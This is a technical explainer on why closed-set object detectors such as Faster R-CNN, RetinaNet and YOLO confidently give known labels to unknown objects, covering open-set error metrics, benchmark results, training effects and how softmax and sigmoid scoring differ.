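# Why object detectors confidently label unseen objects as known classes, and why it matters in deployment

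## What is an object detector, and what goes wrong when it meets a class it was never taught?

An object detector is a program that takes a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "cow" or "car" and a confidence score from 0 to 1. An image classifier, by contrast, gives the whole picture a single label. Detectors run in cars, robots, wildlife cameras and security systems. Most learn from pictures in which people have drawn a box around every object of certain classes and labeled it, and training fixes the list of classes for good. PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of such pictures, has 20 classes, six of them animals: bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep. COCO, a larger collection, has 80. A detector that can report only the classes on its list is called a closed-set detector, and those classes are its known classes.

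The VOC list of classes does not include elephants, so a detector trained on VOC has no correct label for one. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Gunther and colleagues, 2020) shows a widely used detector labelling an elephant as a cow, with a score of 0.96, and as a horse, with a score of 0.93. Researchers call this an open-set error: the detector gives a known label to an unknown object, one whose class is not on its list, with a score high enough for the system to keep the label.

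### From picture to boxes

The detector in the elephant example was *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). It works in two stages. The first finds regions that may contain an object, and the second names what is there. Before these stages, a stack of convolutional layers (banks of small learned filters) turns the picture into a coarse grid of features, lists of numbers that summarise the visual patterns around each point. A 1000 by 600 pixel picture gives a grid of about 60 by 40 positions.

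At every position the detector considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, or about 20,000 for the whole picture. A small network gives each anchor an objectness score for whether it holds an object of any class. In training, anchors are labelled using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and sliding one sideways by half its width lowers the IoU to one third. Ren and colleagues labelled an anchor as an object if its IoU with an annotator's box exceeded 0.7, or if no other anchor had a higher IoU with that box. They labelled it as background if its IoU with every annotator's box was below 0.3, and left the remaining anchors out of training.

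Background therefore includes sky and grass, as well as any object that has no box in a training picture because its class is not on the list. The detector learns its objectness score from the known classes alone, but Dhamija and colleagues found that in the YOLO family of detectors, the score is also high for many unknown objects.

Anchors fit objects only loosely, so the network also outputs four corrections for each anchor. The two horizontal corrections are t_x = (x − x_a)/w_a and t_w = log(w/w_a), where x and w are the centre and width of the corrected box, and x_a and w_a are those of the anchor. The two vertical corrections have the same form. For an anchor 128 pixels wide, a t_x of 0.25 moves the box 32 pixels to the right, and a t_w of 0.69 doubles its width.

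By now many boxes cover the same object. Duplicate removal, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (0.7 at this point), and repeats this on the remaining boxes. About 2,000 candidate regions are left, and the 300 with the highest objectness go on to the second stage.

There the detector cuts out the features under each region, resamples them to a fixed size, computes class scores and a further round of box corrections, and removes duplicates again, as *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) describes. The class scores start as logits, one raw number for each known class and one for background. A softmax function converts each logit to a score by raising e to that logit and dividing by the sum of the same quantity over all classes and background, so the scores for a region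 add up to 1. If the only options are cow, horse and background, with logits of 5, 1 and 1, cow scores about 0.96. Logits of −5, −9 and −9 give cow the same score. The score measures how far cow is ahead of the other options for that region, so a region that matches all of them badly can still score high.

The elephant's two scores add up to more than 1, so they cannot come from a single region and must belong to two boxes. Faster R-CNN removes duplicate boxes separately for each class, so it never deletes a "horse" box for overlapping a "cow" box.

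Finally, the system discards any detection whose confidence falls below a threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that this threshold is usually the value that gives the best mean average precision (mAP) on test images of the known classes. mAP is the standard measure of a detector's accuracy. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the annotator's box reaches some minimum, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Plotting precision against recall at different thresholds gives a curve for each class. The area under that curve is the class's average precision, and mAP is the mean of these values over the known classes.

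This matters for the elephant because the threshold is chosen without regard to how unknown objects score. In the standard tests, a box on an unlisted object lowers precision like any other false detection, but Dhamija and colleagues point out that the tests do not distinguish it from a box on a patch of random texture. A good mAP therefore gives little idea of what the detector will do with an elephant.

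Later designs have changed much of this machinery, but the fixed list of known classes remains. One-stage detectors drop the separate search for regions and predict classes and boxes across the whole feature grid at once, and some recent ones also do without duplicate removal. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in five sizes, which score between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP on COCO. One of its outputs needs no duplicate removal and returns at most 300 detections per picture. Another, denser output has 8,400 candidate positions, each with four numbers for the box and one score per known class. With COCO's 80 classes, that makes 84 numbers per position, none of which stands for "something else".

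### What can become of an unknown object

A closed-set detector can either give an elephant a known label or report nothing above the threshold, in which case the elephant is an ignored object. It can always return no box, and it is trained to do this on a great deal of background. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* that a network built on closed-set assumptions has to choose one of its known classes, which is true of a plain classifier but not of a detector. We therefore need to explain why a detector so often gives the elephant a known label instead of returning no box.

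Researchers disagree on whether a detector should ignore the elephant. Dhamija and colleagues hold that a detector should find what it was trained to find and reject the rest, so they would count an ignored elephant as a success. Miller and colleagues likewise used an error count that is zero as long as the detector gives no unknown object a known label, however many it misses. Montoya and colleagues counter that missing an unknown object can be as dangerous as mislabelling it, and give the example of a detector that misses camels. Each position seems right for some purposes. Ignoring an elephant does no harm in a program that counts cows, but a vehicle that ignores a camel on the road may hit it.

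Some research detectors can also output "unknown", as they are supposed to for the elephant. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) consider this fundamentally difficult because detection requires first deciding what to detect, and the label "unknown" doesn't specify that. In a picture of a bowl of soup, for example, it is unclear whether each piece of carrot is an unknown object. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes a test set that leaves out such pictures for this reason.

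The output is also unreliable at present. *DualMem* (2026) examined what PROB, a strong detector of this type, reported as unknown on a set of COCO images. Only 9.1% of those reports fell on objects of the classes that the test had held back as unknowns. Another 23.9% fell on known objects, and 46.3% matched no labelled object. The last figure probably understates PROB's accuracy, since a real object that no annotator boxed counts as a false report. Such gaps in labelling are common. *Beyond Known Objects* rechecked an existing collection to build its test set and ended up with more than four times as many unknown objects. Missing labels do not explain the 23.9%, however, because those objects were labelled as known classes.

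*Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that detectors can label the same object as known in one box and unknown in another box almost on top of it. Removing duplicate boxes does not reliably resolve the conflict.

### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and mixed unknowns

So far "unknown" has meant only "not on the list". The literature divides it further, according to what the detector saw in training. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, give the division in the form that suits detectors best:

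- **Known** classes have labels in the training pictures, and the detector learns to find them.
- **Known unknown** classes appear in the training pictures without a label, or under the label "background", and the detector learns to ignore them. Grass, trees and sky are the examples that Dhamija and colleagues give.
- **Unknown unknown** classes do not appear in the training pictures at all, so the detector has had no chance to learn to ignore them.

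The division is clear in principle but hard to apply to real image collections, because annotators box only the listed classes. Dhamija and colleagues therefore added a category specific to detection, the mixed unknown. Han, Ren and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* by comparison with classification, where a picture shows either a known class or an unknown one. In detection, a training or test picture may contain both, such as a labelled horse next to an unlabelled object. Unknown objects can therefore be treated as background during training without anyone having recorded their presence.

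We can therefore know that a class is missing from the list without knowing whether it appeared in the detector's training images. Anyone can check that the VOC list has no elephant, but neither the list nor the output "cow 0.96" shows whether an unlabelled elephant appears in some VOC training image.

Miller and colleagues made sure that their detector had never seen certain classes. They kept the first 15 VOC classes as known, treated the other five as unknown, and deleted every training image that contained any of the five. They reserve "open-set error" for errors on objects from classes the detector has never seen, and count a box on a known unknown as an ordinary closed-set error. This narrow definition is rarely workable for a deployed detector, because nobody outside the company may have looked through its training images. The broader definition, which counts any object outside the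 detector's class list as unknown, can be applied with only that list.

### Three errors that look similar

In the same 15-class experiment, Faster R-CNN labeled the sheep in one picture as cows and horses, with scores of up to 98%. Sheep were among the five withheld classes, so these were open-set errors. If the detector had been trained on all 20 classes, the same output would have been a confusion between known classes, and training on more or better pictures of sheep might have corrected it. A detector with no sheep class has no correct label to give, so it can avoid the error only by giving no label.

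A detector can also fail on a known class in unfamiliar conditions. Dhamija and colleagues call these cases "unknown knowns", meaning new views of known objects, altered by weather, image distortion or a change in the object's shape. They show "bottle" labels, with scores of 0.76 and 0.95, in a picture where snow or rain had changed the look of a known object. A neighbouring picture shows a related error, in which an unfamiliar scene led a detector to label plain background as a train with a score of 0.86. Open-set errors could easily have scores this high, so telling the cases apart requires someone to check the picture against the list of known classes.

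Deception is also a different problem, because someone has to cause the error deliberately. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, discuss images that researchers generated to fool classifiers. The networks label these images with high confidence, though no person would see the named object in them. Bendale and Boult attribute this to the closed list of classes, which forces the network to pick a known one, so the two problems may have the same cause. But a detector can label an elephant as a cow when the animal simply walks in front of the camera, without anyone trying to fool it.

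### Where the problem came from

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before they studied it in detectors. In 2013 Scheirer and colleagues gave the name open-set recognition to the task of classifying images when some test images show classes absent from training. Later work on classifiers included Bendale and Boult's on deep networks. Roboticists brought the problem to detection because a robot that moves about freely will keep encountering objects outside the classes it was taught. In a 2018 robotics conference paper, Miller and colleagues ran a COCO-trained detector on rendered indoor scenes with 182 kinds of object, 100 of them outside COCO, and on pictures a robot had taken around a university campus.

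*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection: Open Set* (2020) gave the first formal statement of open-set object detection, along with a test protocol and a measure designed for it, and compared how detectors of several designs handle unknown objects. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) added the requirement that a detector be able to learn an unknown class once someone supplies labels for it.

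## How often does the error occur, and which unknown objects suffer it?

An unknown object that resembles a known class is much more likely to get a known label than one that does not. Montoya and colleagues tested detectors trained on the 20 VOC classes. The detectors mislabelled 24% to 50% of near unknowns, which resemble a known class as a zebra resembles a horse, and 7.5% to 23% of far unknowns, which do not. These rates depend on the thresholds, class lists and counting methods used, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how the errors were counted.

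### Three ways of counting

Suppose a detector is trained to detect only cows and horses, and its test pictures contain 100 of these animals and 40 unknown objects, some of them elephants. Its outputs above the confidence threshold are 80 correct detections, 20 false ones unrelated to the unknown objects, and 12 boxes that label unknown objects as cows or horses. Eight unknown objects get one of these 12 boxes each, two elephants get both a "cow" box and a "horse" box, and the other 30 get none.

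The absolute open-set error (A-OSE), introduced by Miller and colleagues, is the number of boxes that label an unknown object as a known class. Here it is 12.

Wilderness impact (WI), which Dhamija and colleagues proposed, measures how much precision the detector loses when unknown objects are present. Its precision is 80/100, or 0.80, without them and 80/112, or about 0.71, with them. WI is the precision without unknown objects divided by the precision with them, minus 1, or 0.12. Dividing the A-OSE by the 100 other detections gives the same number.

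The normalised open-set error (nOSE) is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector assigns to a known class. Montoya and colleagues define it as the A-OSE divided by the number of unknown objects, but their formula gives this share only if each object counts once. That gives 10/40, or 25%. Counting boxes would give 30%.

Only the nOSE directly measures how often the error occurs. If we doubled the number of unknown objects and the detector behaved as before, the A-OSE would rise to 24 and WI to 0.24, but the nOSE would stay at 25%. WI also needs known objects in the test pictures to make sense, as Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-set object detection*.

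Neither A-OSE nor nOSE penalises ignored objects, so a low value can simply mean that the detector ignores many of them. *NEST* (2026) presents a detector with an "unknown" output. In three of the paper's comparisons, a rival had a lower A-OSE, but the new detector found 1.5 to 1.8 times as many unknown objects.

The A-OSE also depends on how thoroughly the test pictures were labelled. The relabelled test set in *Beyond Known Objects* has almost the same pictures as its predecessor (890 against 897), but 1,853 labelled unknown objects instead of 433. CAT, a detector that knows the 80 COCO classes and can also output "unknown", had an A-OSE of 1,343 with the old labels and 4,131 with the new ones. Both counts exceed the number of labelled unknown objects, so CAT must have put several boxes on some of them. The five detectors in the comparison ranked in the same order under both sets of labels.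 This partly supports the view in *NEST* that sparse labels are enough for the A-OSE. They may be enough to rank detectors, but not to measure how common the error is.

### The choice of threshold

Raising the score threshold removes some open-set errors, and published figures use very different thresholds. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, traced the usual A-OSE setting to publicly released code, which counts every box with a score of at least 0.05. Papers usually report WI at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, used validation images of the known classes to set the threshold for a VOC-trained Faster R-CNN at about 0.57. An A-OSE measured at 0.05 therefore includes many boxes that a user of such a system would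 never see.

The choice of threshold can also change which detector looks best. When Hosoya and colleagues plotted A-OSE and WI for several methods across the range of thresholds, the ranking changed with the threshold. A single published score describes only one setting, which may not be the one a buyer or operator will use.

Raising the confidence threshold only partly solves the problem, because it also discards known objects and some open-set errors score as high as correct detections. Lee and colleagues show a giraffe that Faster R-CNN labelled as a horse with a score of 0.96, the same score as the elephant labelled as a cow.

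### The first comparison of detectors

In 2020, Dhamija and colleagues compared three detectors trained on VOC, each with a different way of rejecting what it should not report. Faster R-CNN relies on its background class. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, scores every known class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. YOLOv2, also one-stage, has an objectness score in addition to its class scores.

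The three detectors responded differently to unknown objects, but none solved the problem. In the paper's example, RetinaNet falsely detects a "cow" with a confidence of 0.77. Dhamija and colleagues concluded that the standard VOC and COCO tests overestimate how well detectors will perform in the real world. Their study is good evidence that the error isn't limited to one design. It is less useful for estimating how often the error occurs today, because the detectors are old and its measure, WI, depends on the mix of known and unknown objects in the test.

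### Objects that the older test never counted

From 2022, many researchers used a test introduced with VOS, a method that trains a detector on synthetic unknowns. In this test, detectors trained on VOC or BDD100K (driving scenes) run on COCO and OpenImages pictures that are supposed to contain no known objects. The test counts every detection in those pictures as wrong and measures how well an added score separates them from correct detections.

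Two measures summarise the result. AUROC is the chance that the method scores a random known detection as more familiar than a random unknown one, so guessing would score 50%. FPR95 is the share of unknown detections that the method accepts as known when its threshold keeps 95% of the known ones. Both measures include only detections, so a camel that the detector draws no box on does not affect either figure.

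Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures. When trained on VOC, it detected nothing in 27% and 36%, respectively. The published AUROC and FPR95 values exclude pictures without detections, so in the worst case they were based on about 40% of the pictures.

Lee and colleagues still used this test in November 2026. Their VOC-trained Faster R-CNN made 1,216 detections on the COCO pictures and 2,171 on the OpenImages pictures. The version trained on BDD100K, with a threshold of about 0.40, made 2,382 on COCO and 1,312 on OpenImages. These counts confirm that false detections are plentiful at realistic thresholds, but they don't give a rate for unknown objects because they include any boxes on bare background and on the few known objects that remained in the test pictures.

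### Near, far and farther unknowns

Measuring the error rate requires knowing where the unknown objects are. Montoya and colleagues built their FindMeIfYouCan test from the older test, using the boxes annotators had drawn around objects in COCO and OpenImages. They removed pictures containing known classes, first automatically by label and then by eye.

For the VOC-trained detectors, they sorted the remaining pictures using a list of near classes: zebra (near horse), bear and fox (near dog), leopard, cheetah and jaguar (near cat), laptop (near television) and bed (near couch). Every other class counts as far. They then added more pictures from the same two collections and checked each one by eye.

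The list is partly a matter of judgement. It puts spoons, forks and carrots near "dining table", although they appear alongside tables but don't look like them. It omits elephants and giraffes, so both count as far unknowns, even though we have seen them labelled "cow" and "horse" with scores of 0.96. Far objects are therefore at lower risk on average, but some still get very confident known labels.

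For BDD100K, Montoya and colleagues removed pictures with people in them and made no near-far split. They call the resulting sets "farther". They checked this label using CLIP, a model that turns pictures into vectors so that similar pictures get similar vectors. The farther sets were less similar to BDD100K's training pictures than either the near or the far sets were to VOC. In all, there are six sets containing 7,767 pictures, with between 908 and 1,873 in each.

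They tested plain Faster R-CNN, Faster R-CNN trained with VOS, the smallest version of YOLOv8 (a one-stage detector), and RT-DETR (a transformer-based detector). An unknown object counts as mislabelled if a box with a known label overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5.

The paper gives the nOSE after adding methods meant to reject unfamiliar detections. Some of these methods rejected almost nothing, so their results are close to the rate of the detector alone. The table shows the highest nOSE, in percent, for each detector and set. The detector's own rate can be at most about 3 percentage points higher.

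| Detector | COCO near | COCO far | OpenImages near | OpenImages far | COCO farther | OpenImages farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 44.6 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS training | 50.0 | 22.6 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 43.6 | 23.2 | 34.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| RT-DETR | 23.8 | 7.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 | 28.6 | 20.6 |

Every detector mislabelled near unknowns about two to three times as often as far unknowns from the same collection. The comparison is fair because each detector used the same class list and threshold for both groups.

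The difference arises largely because the detectors draw boxes around near unknowns more often. Plain Faster R-CNN ignored about 55% of the unknown objects in the COCO near set, 79% in the far set and 95% in the farther set. Whether mislabelling or ignoring an object is worse depends on the use, as in the examples of the cow counter and the vehicle.

The table probably understates how many false labels unknown objects cause, because of the IoU rule. If a detector draws a tight box around an elephant's head and labels it "dog", the box's IoU with the whole elephant is below 0.5, so the elephant counts as ignored even though the user still sees the false label.

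The change from far to farther is harder to interpret because the detectors differ as well as the objects. The detectors tested on farther objects were trained on street scenes with a different list of classes, and their mAP on their own test pictures was only 31 to 33, against 49 to 70 for the VOC versions. Montoya and colleagues report a steady fall from near to farther, averaged over detectors for each family of rejection methods. The table shows such a fall for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, but RT-DETR mislabelled more than a fifth of the farther objects.

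One possible reason is that RT-DETR had already learned COCO's 80 classes before it was trained on VOC or BDD100K. It may have kept its ability to find those objects after losing the labels for them. But the same detector had the lowest rates on the COCO near and far sets, so prior training can't be the full explanation unless it helped in one case and hurt in the other.

### The same object under different class lists

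Whether an object is near, far or known depends on the classes the detector was trained on. A zebra is a near unknown for a detector trained on VOC, which has a horse class, and Han and colleagues show Faster R-CNN labelling a zebra as a horse with high confidence. The zebra is a farther unknown for a detector trained on BDD100K's street classes, and a known object for one trained on COCO, which has a zebra class.

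A longer list removes some open-set errors in this way, but others remain. In *Beyond Known Objects*, where all 80 COCO classes are known, the lowest A-OSE on the relabelled pictures was 308. It came from Deformable DETR, a standard detector, with a small objectness module added and the detector's original training unchanged. The system accepted a known label only above a threshold of 0.25. The 308 boxes fell on at most 17% of the 1,853 unknown objects. This is well below the near rates in the table and similar to the far ones, although the pictures, the detector and the threshold all differ.

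Earlier training complicates this, because RT-DETR had already learned from labelled zebras before it was given the VOC list. Tang and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem in their own detector, which uses a large image encoder pretrained by others. They say the encoder's training images may have included the supposedly unknown classes, and that a stricter test would have to audit or control those images.

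Mixed unknowns also affect detectors trained only on VOC. Ammar and colleagues note that many VOC pictures contain unlabelled objects from the other 60 COCO classes. Training on these pictures should make the detector more likely to ignore those classes later. If so, tests that pair VOC with COCO may understate the error for objects that never appeared in the training pictures. The direction of this effect is a guess, and checking it would require comparing the same classes with and without such exposure.

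Ammar and colleagues built a test that removes this doubt for its own training pictures. They took 228,153 road pictures from OpenImages, treated 50 classes as known and 113 as unknown, and used every picture containing an unknown object only for validation or testing.

### What counts as an unknown object

The nOSE divides by the number of unknown objects, but Hosoya and colleagues point out that the label "unknown" is hard to apply. In their example, a car's tyres, mirrors and headlights may or may not count as separate objects. Two careful annotators could therefore produce very different totals for the same street.

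This affects the rate. If an annotator adds 100 tyres to our invented test and the detector produces no detections for them, the nOSE drops from 25% to about 7%, even though the detector's output hasn't changed. The A-OSE stays at 12, which is one reason to report both.

Hosoya and colleagues propose to limit which objects count as unknown by using a super-class, a broader category that contains all the known classes. If the known classes are animal species, every other animal is an unknown object, and tyres are outside the test. Their examples are a phone app that recognises some species and should detect new ones, and a driver-assistance system that encounters traffic signs from a region it was not trained for. Ammar and colleagues extend the idea to several super-classes at once, since a road scene contains vehicles and animals as well as signs.

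Limiting a test to a super-class makes it possible to count the errors, but it also selects the unknown objects that look most like known ones. The results of FindMeIfYouCan suggest that such a test will show more mislabelling than one that includes all unknown objects, including suitcases and spoons, so an error rate from one kind of test does not apply to the other.

Hosoya and colleagues tested how well detectors report unknown objects as "unknown", rather than how often they mislabel them. They scored detectors by average precision for the "unknown" label, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a simple rule that calls a detection unknown when its best class score is too close to the second best. With this rule, FCOS, a standard one-stage detector, averaged 41.8 on animals and 18.7 on vehicles. On traffic signs, no method averaged more than 9.9, even though the same methods found the known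 signs reasonably well.

Ammar and colleagues point out that low values like these can arise in two ways. A detector scores zero if it finds every unknown sign but gives each one a known label, or if it finds none of them. The first failure could put a wrong speed limit on the driver's dashboard, and the second could leave the dashboard showing no speed limit.

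## Why does the detector box an unknown object and give it a known label?

An open-set error has two parts, a box and a known label. A region gets a box if it looks like an object, and a known label if it scores well for some known class.

### Why an unknown object gets a box

Programs could find objects without a list of classes before they learned to do so from examples. Saito, Hu and colleagues note in *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* that older methods for proposing regions used hand-designed features such as edges and colour contrast. One of these methods, Edge Boxes, scores a box by the contours that lie wholly inside it. Such rules box both an elephant and a cow on a plain because each has a closed outline and stands out from the grass behind it.

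A modern detector learns objectness from the labelled boxes of its known classes, but in practice it also responds to objects outside those classes. *DeepBox* (2015) describes a network that ranks candidate boxes by learned objectness. On categories absent from its training, the network ranked boxes better than Edge Boxes did, except for sports equipment, perhaps because most such objects have clear outlines, which suit Edge Boxes.

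Gu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation*, found that labels for a class made little difference to whether a region proposal network boxed its objects. They trained one network on the 866 more common classes in LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, and another on all of them, then tested both on the 337 rare classes. With 1,000 candidate boxes per picture, average recall (the share of objects that some box covers, averaged over a range of IoU requirements) was 55.6% for the network trained without labels for the rare classes and 57.0% for the one trained with them. With 100 boxes, the figures were 39.3% and 41.1%.

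That result doesn't hold for every collection. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data with Vision and Language Models for Object Detection* (2022) reports almost no loss on LVIS but a clear one on COCO, and attributes the difference to networks learning a better general concept of an object from LVIS. Another possibility is that LVIS's rare classes appear in so few training pictures that training has little chance to teach the network to ignore them, while COCO's classes are everyday things that turn up unlabelled much more often. These comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

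How well a detector boxes unknown objects still depends on the variety of its known classes. In *What leads to generalization of object proposals?*, Wang, Mahajan and Ramanathan (2020) give the example of a model trained on some vehicles, which can box buses and taxis it has never seen but will not box barges and gondolas accurately. On OpenImages, they found that training on a well-chosen quarter of the classes lowered average recall by only 4.3% compared with training on all of them.

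Huang, Geiger and Zhang (2022) similarly note in *GOOD* that a model trained on cars will probably detect trucks but not sandwiches. They attribute this to detectors trained on colour images relying on appearance, including the textures and distinctive parts of the known classes. Learned objectness therefore seems to combine general cues, such as a closed outline, with resemblance to the known classes. This would help explain why the detectors that Montoya and colleagues tested drew boxes around near unknowns more often than around far ones. Looking like a horse makes an object more likely to get a box and, once boxed, more likely to be labelled as a horse.

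### How training suppresses some of the boxes

Training also discourages the detector from boxing unknown objects, because unlabelled objects count as background. The loss that Huang and colleagues write out compares each anchor's predicted object score p with a target of 1 for a labelled object and 0 for background, so an unlabelled elephant has the same target as grass.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the penalty on an anchor with target 0 and score p is −log(1 − p), which is about 0.1 when p is 0.1 and 2.3 when p is 0.9. The higher the object score the network gives an unlabelled elephant, the more strongly training pushes that score down. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) calls this false-negative supervision, since training penalises a correct response.

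Newer detectors based on the transformer design DETR have the same difficulty. Their training matches each labelled object to one prediction and treats all unmatched predictions as background. Zhang, Lu and Betz point out in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (2025) that adding a separate objectness score with yes-or-no targets would not help, because unknown objects would still have the same negative target as background.

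The strength of the effect depends on the loss. RetinaNet uses focal loss, which concentrates training on the examples the detector gets most wrong. Its usual form multiplies the penalty on a background example by the square of the predicted score. Bare sky with a score of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0001, while an unlabelled object with a score of 0.7 gets 0.49, almost 5,000 times as much.

Wang and colleagues suggest that RetinaNet boxed unseen classes less well than Faster R-CNN partly because it had learned to suppress unlabelled objects. Its average recall was 2.4 points lower on classes seen in training and 3.5 points lower on unseen ones. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fully fit their experiment, because they had removed training pictures that contained the held-out classes. Any unlabelled objects that RetinaNet learned to suppress must therefore have belonged to other classes.

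Saito and colleagues tested the effect of background training more directly. They trained Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, on COCO pictures with labels for only the 20 VOC classes. They then measured average recall on COCO's other 60 classes, allowing 100 boxes per picture.

Average recall was 10.9% with ordinary training. Taking background examples mostly from inside the labelled boxes, where unlabelled objects are less likely, raised it to 18.0%. The paper's own method, LDET, raised it to 30.8%. LDET enlarges a small patch of the picture to make a canvas and pastes the labelled objects onto it, which leaves almost nothing unlabelled. It also changes other parts of training, so not all of its gain comes from removing unlabelled objects. The rise to 18.0% is clearer evidence of their effect because only the choice of background examples changed.

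The results varied enormously between classes:

| Held-out class | Average recall, ordinary training (%) | Average recall, LDET (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Bed | 45.2 | 57.6 |
| Microwave | 36.5 | 59.5 |
| Elephant | 28.6 | 67.2 |
| Broccoli | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Carrot | 0.4 | 6.2 |

Saito and colleagues ranked the boxes by the sum of their known-class scores, so the detector found the bears because they scored well as cats, dogs and other known classes. The elephant figures suggest that ordinary training suppressed many boxes the detector could otherwise have drawn. The bear figures hardly changed, possibly because bears are usually photographed alone, so few appeared beside labelled objects in the training pictures.

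A detector can also suppress unknown objects indirectly. *Training-free Boost for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Confidence Aggregation* (2024) notes that boxes on objects from classes the detector wasn't trained on tend to get lower objectness scores, so duplicate removal may delete them when a neighbouring box scores higher.

All of this depends on the unlabelled objects being in the training images. If a class never appeared there, training had no examples on which to lower its objectness score, so its objects get whatever score results from training on the known classes.

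### What the objectness score measures

The early YOLO detectors give each box an explicit objectness score, which their developers described as the probability that the box contains one of the known classes. But the score is also high for many unknown objects, which led Dhamija and colleagues to conclude that it is better understood as "generic objectness" than as known objectness. If it measured only known objectness, an unknown object such as an elephant would score close to zero, and the detector would discard the box whatever its class scores.

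Many detectors have no separate output for telling objects from background, so their confidence score has to do this as well as separate one class from another. *Beyond Known Objects* measured how far apart the confidence scores of known objects, unknown objects and background are in a COCO-trained Deformable DETR. It used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one group's scores must move to match another's. Known objects were 0.530 from background, while unknown objects were only 0.126 from background and 0.405 from known objects.

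Unknown objects were therefore about a quarter of the way from background to known objects. Most got low confidence scores, so a detector with an ordinary threshold would ignore them. Open-set errors come from the minority that score much higher, so any explanation of these errors also has to allow for the many unknown objects that don't cause them.

The paper also tested a score based on how strongly the units in the detector's last hidden layer respond. On this score, unknown objects were 0.195 from background and 0.172 from known objects, about halfway between the two. The hidden layer thus responds to unknown objects more than the confidence score indicates, which suggests that information is lost late in the detector. However, the hidden-layer score also rises for small fragments and for boxes along the edge of the picture.

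*DualMem* reports a similar gap in three detectors that have an "unknown" output. Among the boxes that each detector reported as unknown, the objectness score separated real objects of held-out classes from background with an AUROC of 64.2% in PROB, 52.6% in OW-DETR and 51.6% in HypOW, the last two barely better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the detectors' internal features reached 90.8%, 85.5% and 88.1%.

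The simple classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled examples of the held-out classes, whereas the objectness scores were learned without them. The comparison also covers only boxes that the detectors had already reported as unknown, which probably excluded much of the easy background. Even so, it qualifies the finding about YOLO, because an objectness score can be high on unknown objects and still be poor at distinguishing them from background.

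### How the detector turns a region into a label

Once an unknown object has a box, the result depends on how the detector computes its class scores. Some early detectors, such as OverFeat, had no output for background, so they had to assign every region to a known class. This produced many false detections, and Dhamija and colleagues report that such designs are no longer in use. Most later detectors use one of three designs. In the formulas below, z_c is the logit for known class c and z_b is the logit for background.

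Faster R-CNN and most other two-stage detectors use a softmax with a background class:

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_b) + Σ_k e^(z_k))

The sum includes all known classes. When an object fits no known class, the detector avoids an error only if the background logit is high enough to take most of the total, or if several known classes split the total so evenly that none passes the threshold.

RetinaNet's separate class scores come from a sigmoid function:

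s_c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_c))

Here the scores need not add up to 1, so a person sitting on a chair can score high for both "person" and "chair". No background output competes with the class logits, so an unknown object scores low for every class only if each logit is low. Training lowers the "cow" logit on horses, grass and everything else in the training images that isn't a cow, but if those images contain no elephants, the detector isn't trained to lower it on elephants.

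The early YOLO detectors multiply objectness o by a class score q_c:

s_c = o × q_c

Training adjusts the class score only on boxes that contain a known object. The score therefore indicates which known class is most likely, assuming that one is present, which objectness is supposed to check. Suppose an elephant gets a "cow" score of 0.8. If objectness is generic, meaning it responds to any object, it might be 0.9. The product is then 0.72, and the box passes most thresholds. If objectness instead measured the presence of a known class and came out at 0.1, the product would be 0.08, and most thresholds would remove the box.

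The newest YOLO detectors have dropped this safeguard. The dense output of YOLO26 has no objectness score, so it is closer to RetinaNet's design.

### What the softmax discards

As in the earlier cow and horse example, lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the softmax scores unchanged. To see how a sigmoid differs, take a detector with 20 known classes and a background class. For some region, the logits are 6 for cow, 3 for horse, 2 for background and 0 for each of the other 18 classes. The exponentials of these logits are about 403 for cow, 20 for horse, 7 for background and 18 for the other classes combined. They add up to about 449, so the softmax score for cow is 403/449, or about 0.90.

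If we subtract 5 from every logit, as might happen when the region matches everything less well, cow falls to 1, horse to −2 and background to −3. Each term in the softmax fraction shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out, so the softmax score for cow is still 0.90, but the sigmoid score for cow falls from 0.998 to 0.73. If we subtract 10 instead, the sigmoid score drops to 0.02 and the softmax score stays at 0.90.

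The softmax discards the absolute strength of the evidence because it depends only on the differences between logits. With two options, cow and background, the softmax score for cow equals the sigmoid of z_cow − z_b. A sigmoid detector compares the cow logit with a fixed zero, while a softmax detector compares it with a background logit that can fall at the same time.

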